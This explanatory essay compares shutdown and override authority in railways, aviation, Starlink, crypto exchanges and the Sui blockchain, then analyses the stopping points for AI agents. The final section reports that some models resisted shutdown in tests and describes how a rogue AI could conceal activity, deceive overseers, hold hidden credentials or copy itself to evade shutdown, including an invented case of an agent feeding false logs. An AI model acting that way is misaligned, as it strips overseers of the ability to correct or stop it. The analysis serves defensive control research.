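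In some teams the manager named one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file. The reasoning is similar to that behind the offshore rule giving one person ultimate work authority. These teams scored 26 points higher than ordinary teams on the sepsis task, which closed the gap with single agents, but only 1.5 points higher on the recommender, which could easily be chance. Adding a written safety specification raised the gains to 32 and 8.5 points. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap. That instruction most resembles the situation on an escalator, where everyone may act but no particular person has to.

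The study covers one family of models. If its sepsis result holds more widely, a team should give somebody the job of checking the whole system and the power to change it.

Even a named person with a clear duty may not act. Airline pilots are supposed to break off a landing and go around if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation project that found only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around. These pilots have the authority, controls and training to go around. The industry has responded with automated warnings that are hard to ignore.

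### What a passenger's alarm does

Stopping an escalator is usually safe for everyone on it, but stopping a train may not be. A passenger who smells smoke knows which carriage it is in, the driver knows whether the train is in a tunnel, and control room staff know where the following trains are.

British railways have long treated these kinds of knowledge differently. The first legal duty, in 1868, was to give passengers a way to communicate with the crew, without giving them control of the brakes. The rules were stricter about warning a following train. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, which Perez consulted, the guard of a stranded train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop and could then proceed only with caution. If no further signal came, the driver had to treat that as a danger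 signal. Many railway workers, including gatekeepers, could give this warning, and the driver could not choose to ignore it.

On London's Central line trains in 2013, the effect of a passenger's alarm depended on where the train was. If any part of the train was at a platform, pulling the handle applied the emergency brake, so any passenger could stop the train. Otherwise the train continued to the next station, where passengers could get out and staff could help them. In a tunnel the alarm therefore only alerted the driver, who could speak to the carriage and decide what to do. Line controllers could ask a driver by radio to hold a train at a platform, and they worked with signallers to regulate the trains around it.

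### Holland Park: a stop without an explanation

On 25 August 2013, staff at Notting Hill Gate reported a burning smell from a Central line train whose next stop was Holland Park. *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, found that controllers then had 73 seconds to tell the driver to wait there. One controller was taking over from another at the time. The incoming controller said he had meant to have the train emptied at Holland Park, but it left before he contacted the driver. A colleague was still on the telephone, asking station staff to investigate the smell.

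The train had moved about five metres when a passenger pulled an alarm. Most of the train was still at the platform, so it braked at once. The smoke came from a faulty motor and appeared to end when the train stopped.

Those five metres also changed which rule applied to the doors. If the whole train had been at the platform, the driver would have had to open the doors before investigating. But the front of the train was in the tunnel, where passengers who stepped out could have touched a live rail, so he had to investigate first.

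He asked the passengers over the intercom what was wrong. They shouted that there was a fire, but he thought he heard "fight". About 47 seconds after the train stopped, he called a controller, who did not mention the burning smell. He then walked back into the train without his handheld radio. Passengers set off seven alarms in almost three minutes, but he thought the ones he heard were a single alarm repeating. The intercom made this worse because pressing the talk button after a new alarm cut off the carriage he was speaking to and connected him to the latest one, without displaying which carriage that was.

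The first passenger climbed out between two carriages 100 seconds after the train stopped. On the platform cameras, both controllers could see people escaping. They said they tried repeatedly to call the driver, but he was away from the cab for about two minutes. A manager who was at the station for training reached the platform and opened one set of doors from outside after about three minutes. The driver opened the rest almost a minute later. By then about 13 people, including children, had climbed out over the barriers between carriages.

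Nobody reported an injury. RAIB concluded that passengers were at virtually no risk from fire, while those who climbed out could have fallen onto the track. Unlike railway staff, passengers who believed the stationary train was burning could not regard it as a safe place. An announcement to the whole train might have kept more of them inside.

Much the same thing happened ten years later. In May 2023 a passenger alarm stopped a smoky train at Clapham Common with two carriages in the tunnel and four at the platform. About 100 of an estimated 500 passengers climbed out, according to RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024). In October 2015 a letter from the rail regulator, Eyles (2015), had listed all six of RAIB's earlier recommendations as implemented. One was to review the alarm's design. London Underground did so and proposed no further action,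 according to RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status*. Railway Gazette quotes the chief inspector, Andrew Hall, as saying that staff training had used Holland Park as an example for some years but had later dropped it.

### Überlingen: climb or descend

The train driver at Holland Park got too little information from the control room. On the night of 1 July 2002, an airline crew over southern Germany received two clear but contradictory orders.

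A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev with 69 people on board and a DHL cargo Boeing with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. He was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and was busy with a delayed flight to Friedrichshafen. Maintenance work had disabled his main telephone lines and the visual collision alert on his radar screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict and repeatedly tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

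Both aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that works without help from the ground. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, predicts how close they will come and, if necessary, issues an order to climb or descend. When both aircraft have it, their units coordinate so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other to descend. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the last minute in its 2004 report.

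| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of nearby traffic | TCAS warns of nearby traffic |
| 43 | Controller orders a rapid descent to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb as the crew starts to descend | TCAS orders a descent, and the crew obeys |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
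| 13 | | Crew reports a TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's co-pilot had pointed out the TCAS order to climb, and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know about the contradiction, because his screen did not display TCAS orders. He had turned back to the Friedrichshafen flight and apparently did not hear the Boeing crew's report.

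The aircraft would probably not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller ordered only the Tupolev to descend, which would have left the Boeing at 36,000 feet with the Tupolev passing about 1,100 feet below it. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

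The BFU found that the rules in force were incomplete and partly contradictory about whether to follow the controller or TCAS. According to the Tupolev's operations manual, keeping a lookout and obeying controllers were the most important protection against a collision, and TCAS was an additional aid. The same conflict had nearly caused a collision between two Japan Airlines jets in January 2001, when one crew followed a controller's mistaken order to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. The violent manoeuvre that avoided the collision injured about 100 people.

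In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS order immediately, even if a controller has told them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the order. Once a pilot reports such an order, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Stall and ground-proximity warnings take precedence over TCAS.

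There are good reasons to prefer TCAS to the controller in those few seconds. It updates its measurements about once a second, much faster than a typical long-range radar, and it coordinates directly with the other aircraft, while a controller has to speak to one crew at a time. Still, TCAS can't force a pilot to comply, and if one crew disobeys, obeying can become dangerous for the other, as happened here. Engineers later improved the software's ability to reverse its orders when one aircraft does not comply.

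### Whose order should win

A precedence rule could always favour the most cautious order. This works for a crane, where anyone's stop signal overrides an order to hoist, but it goes wrong when a train is on fire in a tunnel. Suppose the train is travelling at 15 metres per second and the next station is 900 metres away, so it can reach the platform in one minute. If a passenger's alarm stops it where it is, people walking to that station at one metre per second need 15 minutes, perhaps through smoke. In Baku in October 1995, a burning metro train stopped in a tunnel and 289 people died. An electrical fault stopped that train, but an alarm that always applied the brakes could leave passengers in the same position. The rule also fails when no order is clearly the cautious one. The Tupolev could not stop in mid-air, and neither climbing nor descending was safer in itself.

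Giving priority to *the nearest party* makes use of local knowledge, such as a signal person's view of a worker under the load. But the nearest party may see a symptom and misjudge the danger. Passengers at Holland Park were closest to the smoke and wrongly concluded that the train was on fire. If they had been able to overrule the driver and open every door, some might have stepped out beside a live rail. For this reason, London Underground does not fit emergency door releases on its trains.

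Following *the latest order* makes sense when one person gives all the orders and may need to correct a mistake. When two parties can't hear each other, it can lead to repeated reversals. Under this rule the Tupolev's crew would have had to descend 43 seconds before the collision, climb at 36 seconds, descend again at 29 and climb again at 8. A heavy aircraft can't reverse direction that quickly. Delays make the rule worse, because an old order can arrive after a newer one. The rule also lets someone who forges a stop command override earlier orders just by sending it last.

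A rule that favours *a named authority* avoids these reversals, but fails if that authority lacks the facts or nobody can reach it. The Tupolev's crew in effect treated the controller as the named authority, but he did not know what TCAS had ordered. The driver at Holland Park was in charge of the train but had no contact with controllers who could see people climbing out of it.

The 2003 aviation rule also names an authority, but only for one kind of danger and only while that danger lasts. It gives priority to the system with the most current information about the danger, lists the exceptions in advance and then returns authority to the controller. The Überlingen collision supports this approach over the other three, provided that all the parties learn the same rule. Where a halt is nearly always safe, as with a crane or an escalator, letting any stop order override other orders is simpler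 and needs less training. Railways need both approaches because the safer choice depends on where the train is. They therefore need a rule for trains that are only partly at a platform, and staff who have practised using it.

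## Starlink, Bybit and Sui: control by one party or a few

A precedence rule like the one for TCAS helps only if at least two parties can make their orders take effect. Sometimes control that appears to be shared is in practice held by one company, by whoever controls one piece of software, or by a small group. In Ukraine, a satellite company openly controlled a service that the army relied on. At the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, thieves controlled what all the signers saw. On the blockchain Sui, a small group of operators agreed to freeze a thief's money.

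### Starlink: one company's switch

Starlink is the satellite internet service of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk activated it in Ukraine within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. By April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals, the dishes that connect users to the satellites. Troops use them to reach their commanders, fly drones and aim artillery.

A Reuters investigation from July 2025, reprinted in Insurance Journal (2025), examined a loss of Starlink coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. Three people familiar with the events said Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection and artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official said troops failed to encircle a Russian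 position at Beryslav as a result. Ukraine later retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" without saying what was wrong with it. Musk had written a few months earlier that the company would never do such a thing. The outage is better documented than the order. A Ukrainian signals specialist and a drone expert described it under their own names, although one recalled several hours without service and the other several days. The evidence for the order comes from the three unnamed people. They believed Musk feared that Ukrainian advances could provoke Russian nuclear retaliation, a fear some senior American officials shared. Reuters could not establish the motive, the exact date or how long the outage lasted.

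In a separate dispute over Crimea, Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable coverage there. Musk replied that there had never been any coverage, and that he had refused a request to provide it for a Ukrainian attack. Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. Refusing to start a service and cutting one off both use a veto over whether it runs, but a cut does more damage to troops who have already planned around the service. It also leaves them in an unsafe state, because they are still in battle and can no longer see the battlefield.

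There were few checks on the order in 2022. SpaceX's engineers could have refused it, but they complied. Ukrainian officials phoned the Pentagon during the outage but learned little about its cause. Poland had bought about half of Ukraine's terminals and paid for their subscriptions, but its main threat as a customer was to stop paying, which would also have ended the service. Ukraine couldn't switch to a competitor either. Even in 2025, OneWeb, the nearest rival, had about 650 satellites in low orbit, compared with more than 7,900 for SpaceX.

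Fortune (2023) reported that American senators had asked that year why Musk, and not a government official, was deciding when Ukraine could use Starlink. By then the Pentagon had signed a contract to pay for the service in Ukraine. The contract's terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they forbid SpaceX from cutting it off.

Ukraine gained some control over the terminals in February 2026. Russian troops had been using terminals imported through third countries and registered to front men, and by the end of 2025 they were attaching them to attack drones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). SpaceX could locate every terminal, according to a network builder quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (2026). But near the front line, a terminal's location does not show which side is using it. Ukraine could tell which users were on its side, so its government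 set up a whitelist. *Countering russian drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, tells soldiers to register terminals through military systems, companies through a government website and civilians at service centres. SpaceX blocks any terminal in Ukraine that is not on the list.

The whitelist cut off Russian users, but also some Ukrainian units that had not promptly submitted details of privately owned terminals, according to a ministerial adviser quoted by UNN. Ukrinform's *Verified Starlink terminals operational as Russian access blocked* reports that officials at first updated the list once a day. A unit that missed an update could therefore wait a day for service.

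Under this arrangement, either Ukraine or SpaceX can stop a Starlink terminal from working. The whitelist therefore let Ukraine disconnect its enemy, but it did not prevent SpaceX from cutting off Ukraine.

That became clear eight months later, on the night of 13–14 October 2026, when Ukrainian forces began losing connections on fast-moving drones that used Starshield, the military version of Starlink. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) says that SpaceX gave no warning. By 15 October the terminals worked again at up to 160 kilometres per hour, according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). The speed limit hampered strike drones and the interceptors that Ukraine uses against Russian drones.

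The explanations conflict. Two American officials and one Western official told Reuters that the White House had directed the Pentagon to restrict the service. Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026) notes that they did not specify who issued the order. A senior official denied that President Trump had requested it, and the White House cited a "technical malfunction", which is hard to reconcile with a new speed limit. According to Sputnik's *Ukraine Military Violated Starlink Terms of Service* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet, Musk said that Ukraine had broken the terms of service by using the civilian system for drone attacks and that SpaceX had closed the loophole. Senator Thom Tillis announced an investigation into the Pentagon's role, but a later inquiry could not undo the disruption to missions. At the end of the month, Khimich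 (2026), in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, expected no quick resolution.

If Reuters's sources are right, the US government can now also stop the service, which makes it easier to cut. Ukraine would be safer with a second network. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, recommended duplicate systems for wartime. A second network would also help with accidents, such as the software fault that took Starlink down along the entire front for about two and a half hours in July 2025. Ukrainian officials told Reuters that alternatives would take time and money.

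### Bybit: several signatures and one display

Bybit had deliberately divided its authority. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that the exchange needed approval from at least three signers to move money from one of its main wallets. On 21 February 2025 the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer, and thieves took $1.46 billion (the figure in *Communications of the ACM*).

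The signers all used software from the same outside supplier. Attackers had compromised a developer's computer there and changed what the signers saw. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) explains that the signers' approvals actually replaced the wallet's rules and gave the attackers control of it. The attackers did not have to break the cryptography or recruit one of the signers, as a plotter in a missile crew would have to recruit a crewmate. This was a common-cause failure, and a fourth or fifth signer looking at the same display would have added almost no protection.

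The signers may have had another chance to notice the fraud. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the rival exchange Binance, asked how it got past the verification step on several signers' hardware devices. He wondered whether they had signed blind, without readable details of the transaction, or had failed to check properly. If they signed blind, the devices kept their keys safe but gave them no second way to check what they were signing.

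Real independence would have required separate software, separate evidence and separate channels:

- **Separate software:** at least one signer would examine each transaction with a program from another supplier, on a computer that the first supplier could not update.
- **Separate evidence:** each signer would check what the transaction would actually do, and not a description of it. European payment rules contain a similar idea, since a customer's authentication code must be specific to the amount and the payee and becomes invalid if either changes.
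- **Separate channels:** signers would get the expected details directly from whoever requested the transfer, by a route that does not pass through the signing software.

These measures work best together. A signer who called a colleague and asked only whether a transfer was due might have received an honest yes. The call would have helped only if the two had compared the expected details with an accurate reading of the transaction.

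Thieves have defeated signing quorums in other ways. Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026), in *Lessons Not Learned*, examined 72 attacks on bridges, the systems that move tokens between blockchains. In eleven attacks, thieves obtained enough signers' keys to approve a release, at a cost of about $1.1 billion. In seven more, they deceived the signers with a forged event on the other blockchain, at a cost of $318 million. The Ronin bridge required five of nine signatures, and in March 2022 thieves who had obtained five keys took about $615 million. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) attributes the theft to too little separation between the computers that held the keys.

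A limit on withdrawals can reduce the harm even when all the signers fail. Suppose that an allowance C can leave at once, that it refills at a rate r, and that staff need a time Δ to notice the theft and stop everything. Ahmadvand and colleagues point out that the loss is then at most

C + rΔ,

or the whole sum held, if that is smaller. With an allowance of $1 million that refills at $1 million a day and a stop after one hour, thieves get about $1.04 million. A large exchange would need a bigger allowance. With $50 million in place of $1 million, an invented figure, the loss would be about $52 million, less than 4% of what Bybit lost.

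The limit works only if the attackers cannot remove it. At Bybit, the false approval replaced the wallet's own rules, so it would also have removed a limit written into them. Changes to the rules therefore need a waiting period and a separate party who can cancel them. In four of the seven bridge attacks for which Ahmadvand and colleagues know the timing, the theft came within an hour after a change in owner, signers or other powers. Without a waiting period, an alert would probably have come too late.

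Recovering the money takes much longer than stealing it. In August 2026, almost 18 months after the theft, Bybit (2026) announced that it had sued North Korea and obtained a court order freezing stolen assets.

### Sui: a freeze by a third of the votes

On 22 May 2025 a thief exploited a programming error in Cetus, the largest exchange on the Sui network, and took about $223 million. The freeze that followed took hours. Sui's validators, the operators who jointly run the network, process its transactions. Each validator's vote counts in proportion to its stake, which is the tokens that it and its supporters have pledged.

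In ITC.ua's timeline, the theft began just before 10:31 UTC and monitoring systems detected an anomaly at 10:40. Cetus shut its main pools of money at 10:57 and disabled all the relevant contracts at 11:20. That prevented further theft but did not affect money that had already left. At 12:50, validators began refusing transactions from the thief's addresses, which froze $162 million, about 73% of the stolen money. Most of the rest had already moved to other blockchains, where the validators could not freeze it.

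The validators' stop thus came more than two hours after the first alert. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) covers 52 emergency interventions on blockchains and gives median times of about 30 minutes for a fixed set of key holders and 60 to 90 minutes for a committee with delegated powers. Votes by a whole community take days or weeks. Sui combined a quick freeze with a later vote on what to do with the money.

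Nobody voted on the freeze itself. Each validator has a file listing addresses whose transactions it will ignore, and the validators added the thief's addresses in coordination with the Sui Foundation, which supports the network, as Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test* describes. A transaction needs the approval of validators holding about two thirds of the stake, so validators holding just over one third can block it. Because stakes are unequal, these can be fewer than a third of the validators. According to Chainflow, one of the validators, 19 entities hold more than a third of the stake, enough to freeze an account on a network of 114 validators.

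Validators could not return the money just by refusing transactions, because the thief still held the keys to the accounts. They voted on a software upgrade that would let a specified address act for the thief's accounts in exactly two transactions. The Sui Foundation required that validators holding more than half of the stake vote yes or no, and that the yes votes outweigh the no votes. Under these rules, just over a quarter of the stake could have approved the seizure, less than it takes to freeze an account, although validators would still have had to install the upgrade. The Foundation excluded its own stake from the count. The vote opened on 27 May and ended early with 90.9% in favour.

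The money went to a wallet that needed four of six keys to make a payment. Cetus, the Foundation and the security firm OtterSec held two keys each, so any two of them could move the money, even if the third objected. The same three had coordinated the freeze, so they were not outside reviewers of it.

Defenders of the freeze saw it as an emergency stop that worked. Tavus, in *Decentralised networks are not anarchy networks*, argues that validators have real responsibilities and are not passive observers. Chainflow compares the freeze to first aid, which stopped the bleeding and left time to decide on treatment. It voted for the recovery but thought two days was too little time for validators to consult the people whose stake they represented.

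Critics objected more to the validators' power to freeze funds than to its use against a thief. Bitcoinist's *SUI’s $220 Million Crypto Hack Fuels Centralization Backlash* reports that Justin Bons, founder of an investment firm, accused the validators of colluding to censor transactions. In *How Did Sui Freeze $160M from a Hacker?*, Haotian asks who decides what counts as stolen and whose money the validators will freeze next. The Crypto Valley Journal suggests that a government could ask the Foundation to have someone's transactions blocked.

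The Foundation replied that it cannot block addresses or control validators. It has no formal power to do either, but it can influence validators in other ways. It has delegated stake to many of them, which Chainflow calls a source of conflicts of interest. Blockworks adds that a validator needed 30 million SUI tokens in stake, worth about $114 million, so a strong suggestion from the Foundation might be hard to decline. Validators can still depend on the Foundation when its own stake is left out of the count.

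There is some evidence of resistance. Sui's main developer, Mysten Labs, proposed code that would have let a recovery transaction bypass the usual signature checks, but withdrew it within hours after a backlash. The validators then openly approved a narrower version. This was an easy case because almost everyone agreed that the money was stolen, so we can't infer from it how many validators would refuse a government that wanted to freeze a dissident's account.

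Removing the list of blocked addresses would make a freeze slower but not impossible, since validators on any network can ignore an address if enough of them agree. Bybit (2025) reported that 16 of 166 blockchains it examined already had code for freezing funds. Letting emergency powers expire also carries a risk. When thieves attacked the exchange Balancer in November 2025, staff could pause newer pools but not older ones whose pause period had run out, according to Elem and Talmon. They recommend letting emergency powers lapse only once the code has met set security standards, and requiring regular reauthorisation for committees that hold such powers. Sui would answer more of the critics' objections by publishing a rule on what justifies a freeze, and requiring a vote within days to continue one, than by removing the list.

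### Five tests of independence

Counting the parties gives little idea of how divided control is, so Ahmadvand and colleagues look beyond a bridge's signature count. They give a bridge the lowest score if most of its signers belong to one party, if one party can replace its verifiers without delay, or if all its signers rely on one supplier for their data. The same approach can be applied to Starlink, Bybit and Sui, with two further questions about governments and refusal.

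| Test | Starlink in Ukraine | Bybit | Sui |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership: does one owner control enough of the parties? | Yes, SpaceX owns the network | Yes, all the signers worked for Bybit | No, but many validators depend on the Foundation's stake |
| Jurisdiction: could one government compel enough of them? | Yes, SpaceX is an American company | Probably, through their employer | Yes, if validators with a third of the stake are within its power |
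| Suppliers: do they all need the same product? | Yes, with no equal substitute | Yes, one signing interface | Largely, since they run the same core software |
| Information: can each check the facts separately? | Ukraine sees that a link has failed, but not why | No, the display was the same for all | Yes, transactions are public, though many may copy a shared list of addresses |
| Ability to refuse: can a party say no and make it count? | SpaceX can, but Ukraine cannot refuse a cut | Yes, but no signer saw a reason to | Yes, though refusing may cost a validator support |

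A system that passes most of the tests can still fail. If Bybit had hired its three signers from three companies in three countries, it would have passed on ownership and jurisdiction but still lost the money, because all three would have trusted the same display. Ahmadvand and colleagues score a token on its weakest deployment, and it makes sense to judge shutdown authority by its weakest test result in the same way.

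The answers also depend on the action. Suppose validators with 35% of Sui's stake were in one country. Its government could order them to freeze any account, and the other 65% could not prevent it. But it could not move the money, because that requires about two thirds of the stake. A network can therefore be well protected against seizure but poorly protected against a wrongful stop. Starlink has a similar weakness, since Ukraine can block a terminal but cannot keep one connected.

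The ability to refuse is the hardest to judge from documents, because it shows only when somebody has a reason to refuse. Drills would give better evidence. An exchange could send its signers harmless transfers that do not match the original request and count how many they reject. If each of three signers misses one in ten, but all three miss the same transfer far more often than one time in a thousand, they are relying on something in common. Ukrainian units could switch off Starlink during an exercise and see whether they can still communicate. Sui's validators could receive an unjustified freeze request on a test network without knowing that it was a drill.

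## A running AI system: who controls each point where it can be stopped

The Sui blockchain's validators all run much the same software and see the same transactions. The companies behind an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks, usually run different parts of it, and each sees little of what happens in the others. Each can stop its own part, but the rest may keep running.

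### How an agent orders towels

Suppose a hotel uses an agent to keep its linen cupboard stocked. The agent consists of a program and a model. The program is conventional software that runs on a server the hotel rents from a cloud company. The model is a trained neural network that takes in and produces text. It runs on an AI developer's servers, which contain specialised processors. Those servers are in a data centre that buys electricity from a utility.

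On Monday morning the program sends the model the stock list, the hotel's instructions and a list of tools it may use. The model returns text that requests an order of 40 towels. The program checks that the hotel allows such an order, logs in to the supplier's website with a stored *credential* (a password or digital key) and places the order. It then sends the supplier's confirmation to the model, which requests a calendar entry for the delivery. This exchange continues until the task is finished.

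The model's text has no effect until the program acts on it. In Perez's example, a model can request that an email be sent, but only the program with access to the account can send it. The hotel can therefore stop the orders by revoking a credential or closing an account, whatever text the model produces. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so a reliable stop has to depend on controls outside the model.

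### Six stopping points

Perez identifies six points at which someone can halt a running agent. Applied to the hotel, they look like this:

| Stopping point | Who usually controls it | What a stop achieves | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | AI developer | The model makes no new requests | The program may carry out requests it already has |
| Connections to tools | Hotel | The agent loses that tool | The program may retry or find another route |
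| The program's server | Hotel or cloud company | The program stops | Someone may start it again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | AI developer | The model stops answering | The program runs on, with orders already under way |
| Processors | Chip maker or regulator | The model has nothing to run on | Chips already sold, because export controls cover buying them and not running them |
| Power supply | Utility or data centre | Equipment in the building goes off | Everything outside the building |

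None of these stops cancels the towels already on order, and cutting the power may corrupt the logs that would show what the agent had done. Perez therefore suggests delaying some actions before they become irreversible, for example by holding a payment before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. The July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face revealed another stopping point, the channel through which a group of agents communicated.

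The agent needs a model, a server and a supplier account to order towels. A party that controls one of these can stop the agent alone only if the agent can't replace that part. Suppose the agent can call any of three developers' models and can restart on either of two cloud companies' servers, but has an account with only one supplier. Stopping it through the models takes all three developers, stopping it through the servers takes both cloud companies, and stopping it through the account takes only the supplier. The smallest number of parties that can stop the agent is the number of alternatives for the part that has the fewest.

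This is a simple way to choose a stopping point, but it works only if someone knows what the alternatives are. If the agent has opened accounts that nobody at the hotel knows about, closing the known one may not stop it.

### The escalation ladder and the intervention owners

Perez's list is not a shutdown sequence. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, do propose an order for responding to an AI system that has escaped its operators' control. Their ladder has six rungs:

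1. The developer or the company using the system detects the problem. This fails if the system conceals its activity or nobody is watching closely enough.
2. The developer or cloud company disconnects the system from the network or revokes its credentials. This fails if the system has credentials that nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. This fails if copies are running on other companies' equipment.
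4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility. This fails if the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised.
5. The authorities compel network companies to disconnect the facility. This fails if they miss one connection.
6. A utility, grid operator or government cuts the electricity. This fails if backup power takes over or the system can use computers abroad.

Cutting power comes last because it is the least precise and most disruptive response. It matters only if the developer won't or can't act, the system has turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all of these failures by deceiving or coercing the people in charge. Colgan and colleagues therefore treat the failure of every earlier response as a common-cause failure that a hostile system would try to bring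 about.

The paper illustrates this with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased equipment. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and feeds the firm false logs. The model's developer cannot stop the agent because the licence gives the developer no control over it or the machines it runs on.

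*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from the Georgetown University policy institute CSET, uses the term *intervention owner* for whoever has technical control of a particular stop. This may not be the company that developed or owns the technology. The paper also notes that the same kind of stop can vary in reach. A network company can block one internet address or many, and someone with control of the hardware can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

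Before ordering a precise stop, though, officials need to know where the incident comes from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, and how to check that it worked. A utility, for example, can see how much electricity a building uses, but not which chips inside are serving the hotel.

The hotel example illustrates the effects of this difference. Suppose a fault makes the agent forget each confirmation and place another $500 order every two minutes. The response times are invented. If a storekeeper notices the confirmations and the hotel revokes the supplier login after six minutes, the agent will have spent $1,500, and nothing else at the hotel stops. If the cloud company has to trace the orders and shut down the server, which takes four hours, the agent spends $60,000 and the hotel's booking system on the same server goes down too. If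 everyone waits for a utility to cut power to the model's data centre, which takes two days, the agent spends $720,000 and thousands of other customers lose service. Even then, the orders may continue if the developer sends the hotel's requests to another data centre.

The utility has the widest reach of the three, but it is the slowest and knows the least about the orders. This is common, because a stop that affects many bystanders needs more justification, and the people who can carry it out are often far from the evidence. But if an agent has broken into a few hundred organisations, shutting down the servers it runs on may be much faster than revoking its access at each one.

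### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues conclude that officials could not quickly and lawfully stop an escaped AI system in the United States by cutting its power. They consider a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, because people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. Even in this favourable case, they call disconnecting the system from the grid "at best a weak backstop".

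Engineers design data centres to survive the loss of the grid. According to Occam Edge's infrastructure analysis *Dark Gigawatts*, backup systems respond in turn. Capacitors in the newest server hardware respond within milliseconds, and battery-backed supplies in under a second. Each system carries the load until slower ones can take over.

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has an exceptional concentration of data centres, has had several such events. In February 2025 a high-voltage line malfunctioned, and about 40 data centres that had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes switched to backup power at the same moment (Blunt and Hiller 2026, *A New Threat to Power Grids*). On 22 July 2026 another line failed, and about 3,800 megawatts of demand moved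 to backup power (Wharton 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). It was the largest such transfer that PJM, the regional grid operator, had experienced.

These sites switched to backup power in moments, and it can also last. Data centres in Loudoun County used it for several days after a substation fire in the summer of 2025, according to Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, which cites Virginia's environment agency.

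Backup power also makes cutting the grid supply least useful when officials most need it, which is when the data centre's operator refuses to help. A willing operator can turn off the servers directly, but one that refuses still controls the backup generators, which the utility cannot turn off.

Suppose, for illustration, that a court takes ten hours to order a utility to cut a site's grid power, the utility takes two hours to comply, and the site's generators have fuel for 36 hours. The servers go off after 48 hours, or later if a fuel truck gets through. If the court instead orders the operator to shut down the servers and the operator obeys within an hour, they go off after 11 hours. A court order should therefore cover what happens inside the building as well as the grid connection. Colgan and colleagues regard the courts as the realistic route to a shutdown if private firms will not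 act voluntarily.

Even ten hours may be optimistic. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) says that US electricity rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for a computer system that endangers people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order a disconnection, but the agent might have copied itself elsewhere by then.

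Existing emergency powers over electricity are meant to protect the grid, not to stop AI systems. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their backup generators so that residents could have more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An October order lets a distributor direct large customers to backup power if needed (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Both measures relieve the grid while the computers keep running. A Texas law lets utilities forcibly disconnect large users such as data centres, but pv magazine describes it as a measure for grid emergencies, so it might not cover a dangerous agent when electricity is plentiful.

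Some sites will barely depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that Occam Edge tracks 12 projects with on-site power as their main supply and a total announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts, though some may not open. Losing the main supply need not stop the computers. When the gas turbines at a small off-grid data centre in Virginia failed for 24 hours in July 2026, the site ran on diesel generators.

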